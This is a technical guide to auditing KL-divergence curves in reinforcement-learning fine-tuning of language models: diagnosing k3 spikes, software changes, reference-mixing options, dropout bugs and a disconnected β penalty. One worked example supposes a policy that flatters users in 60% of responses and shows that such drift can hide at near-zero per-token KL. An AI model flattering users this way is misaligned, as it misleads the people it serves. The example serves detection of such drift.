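A sudden spike in k3 often comes from very few tokens. A single token with a log-ratio of −10 has a k3 of about 22,000. In a batch of 100,000 tokens, it raises the average k3 by 0.22 nats per token but lowers the average k1 by only 0.0001. The auditor should rescore the tokens with the largest k3 at higher numerical precision. If their log-ratios shrink to ordinary values, the spike was a numerical error. Otherwise, the auditor should calculate the exact sum on fresh samples. If that sum has also risen, the policy as a whole has moved. If it is stable,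 the spike probably came from a few tokens that the policy has nearly stopped using.

If the spike began after a change to the generation software, the software is the first thing to check. When outputs change after a speedup, Verma advises measuring the KL from text generated in the standard 16-bit format and checking whether a mixture-of-experts model now selects different experts. Running the old and new software on the same weights helps distinguish a software problem from a change in the policy.

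If the KL curve stays flat while the model's behavior changes, the code may be comparing the policy with a recent copy of itself. TRL has an option, off by default, that replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mix of 60% current policy and 40% old reference. Someone may also have read the wrong curve. Ai2 lists a separate approximate KL for monitoring stability, and in PPO code such a metric usually compares the policy with the version that generated the batch. Measuring the policy's KL from the original weights shows whether either problem is the cause.

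The curve may also be correct but hard to read. Suppose the policy flatters the user in 60% of responses and the reference does so in 5%. The reverse KL must then be at least

0.6 · log(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.95) = 1.14 nats

Over 1,000 tokens, this could be as little as 0.0011 nats per token, which would look like zero on most plots. The same formula can also help detect measurement errors. If the measured total on these prompts were only 0.3 nats, either the KL or the behavior rates would have to be wrong. If the total is consistent with the formula, the policy has probably amplified a behavior the reference already had.

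If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, a KL clearly above zero before the first update usually indicates a bug. Hugging Face notes that dropout can make a model give different log-probabilities for the same input, and TRL doesn't disable it by default. If turning dropout off doesn't bring the KL to zero, the auditor can compare the weights and then the prompt templates. Lambert says a very large KL later in training also usually means a bug or a broken model.

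If changing β doesn't change the drift, the penalty may be disconnected, misdirected or too weak. To distinguish these cases, the auditor sets all the grader's scores to zero on a saved batch and measures the gradient at β and 10β, before any clipping. A gradient of zero means the penalty isn't connected to the weights. A nonzero gradient that is no larger at 10β suggests that normalization is the cause.

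A gradient that grows tenfold could still be noise, as with k1 in the loss. To rule this out, the auditor trains a copy of the final policy briefly on the penalty alone and measures the reverse KL on fresh samples before and after. A working penalty should reduce the KL. Comparing the drift at two values of β would be misleading here, because Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. With no reward term in the loss, even a correct penalty would move the weights by almost the same amount at β and 10β.
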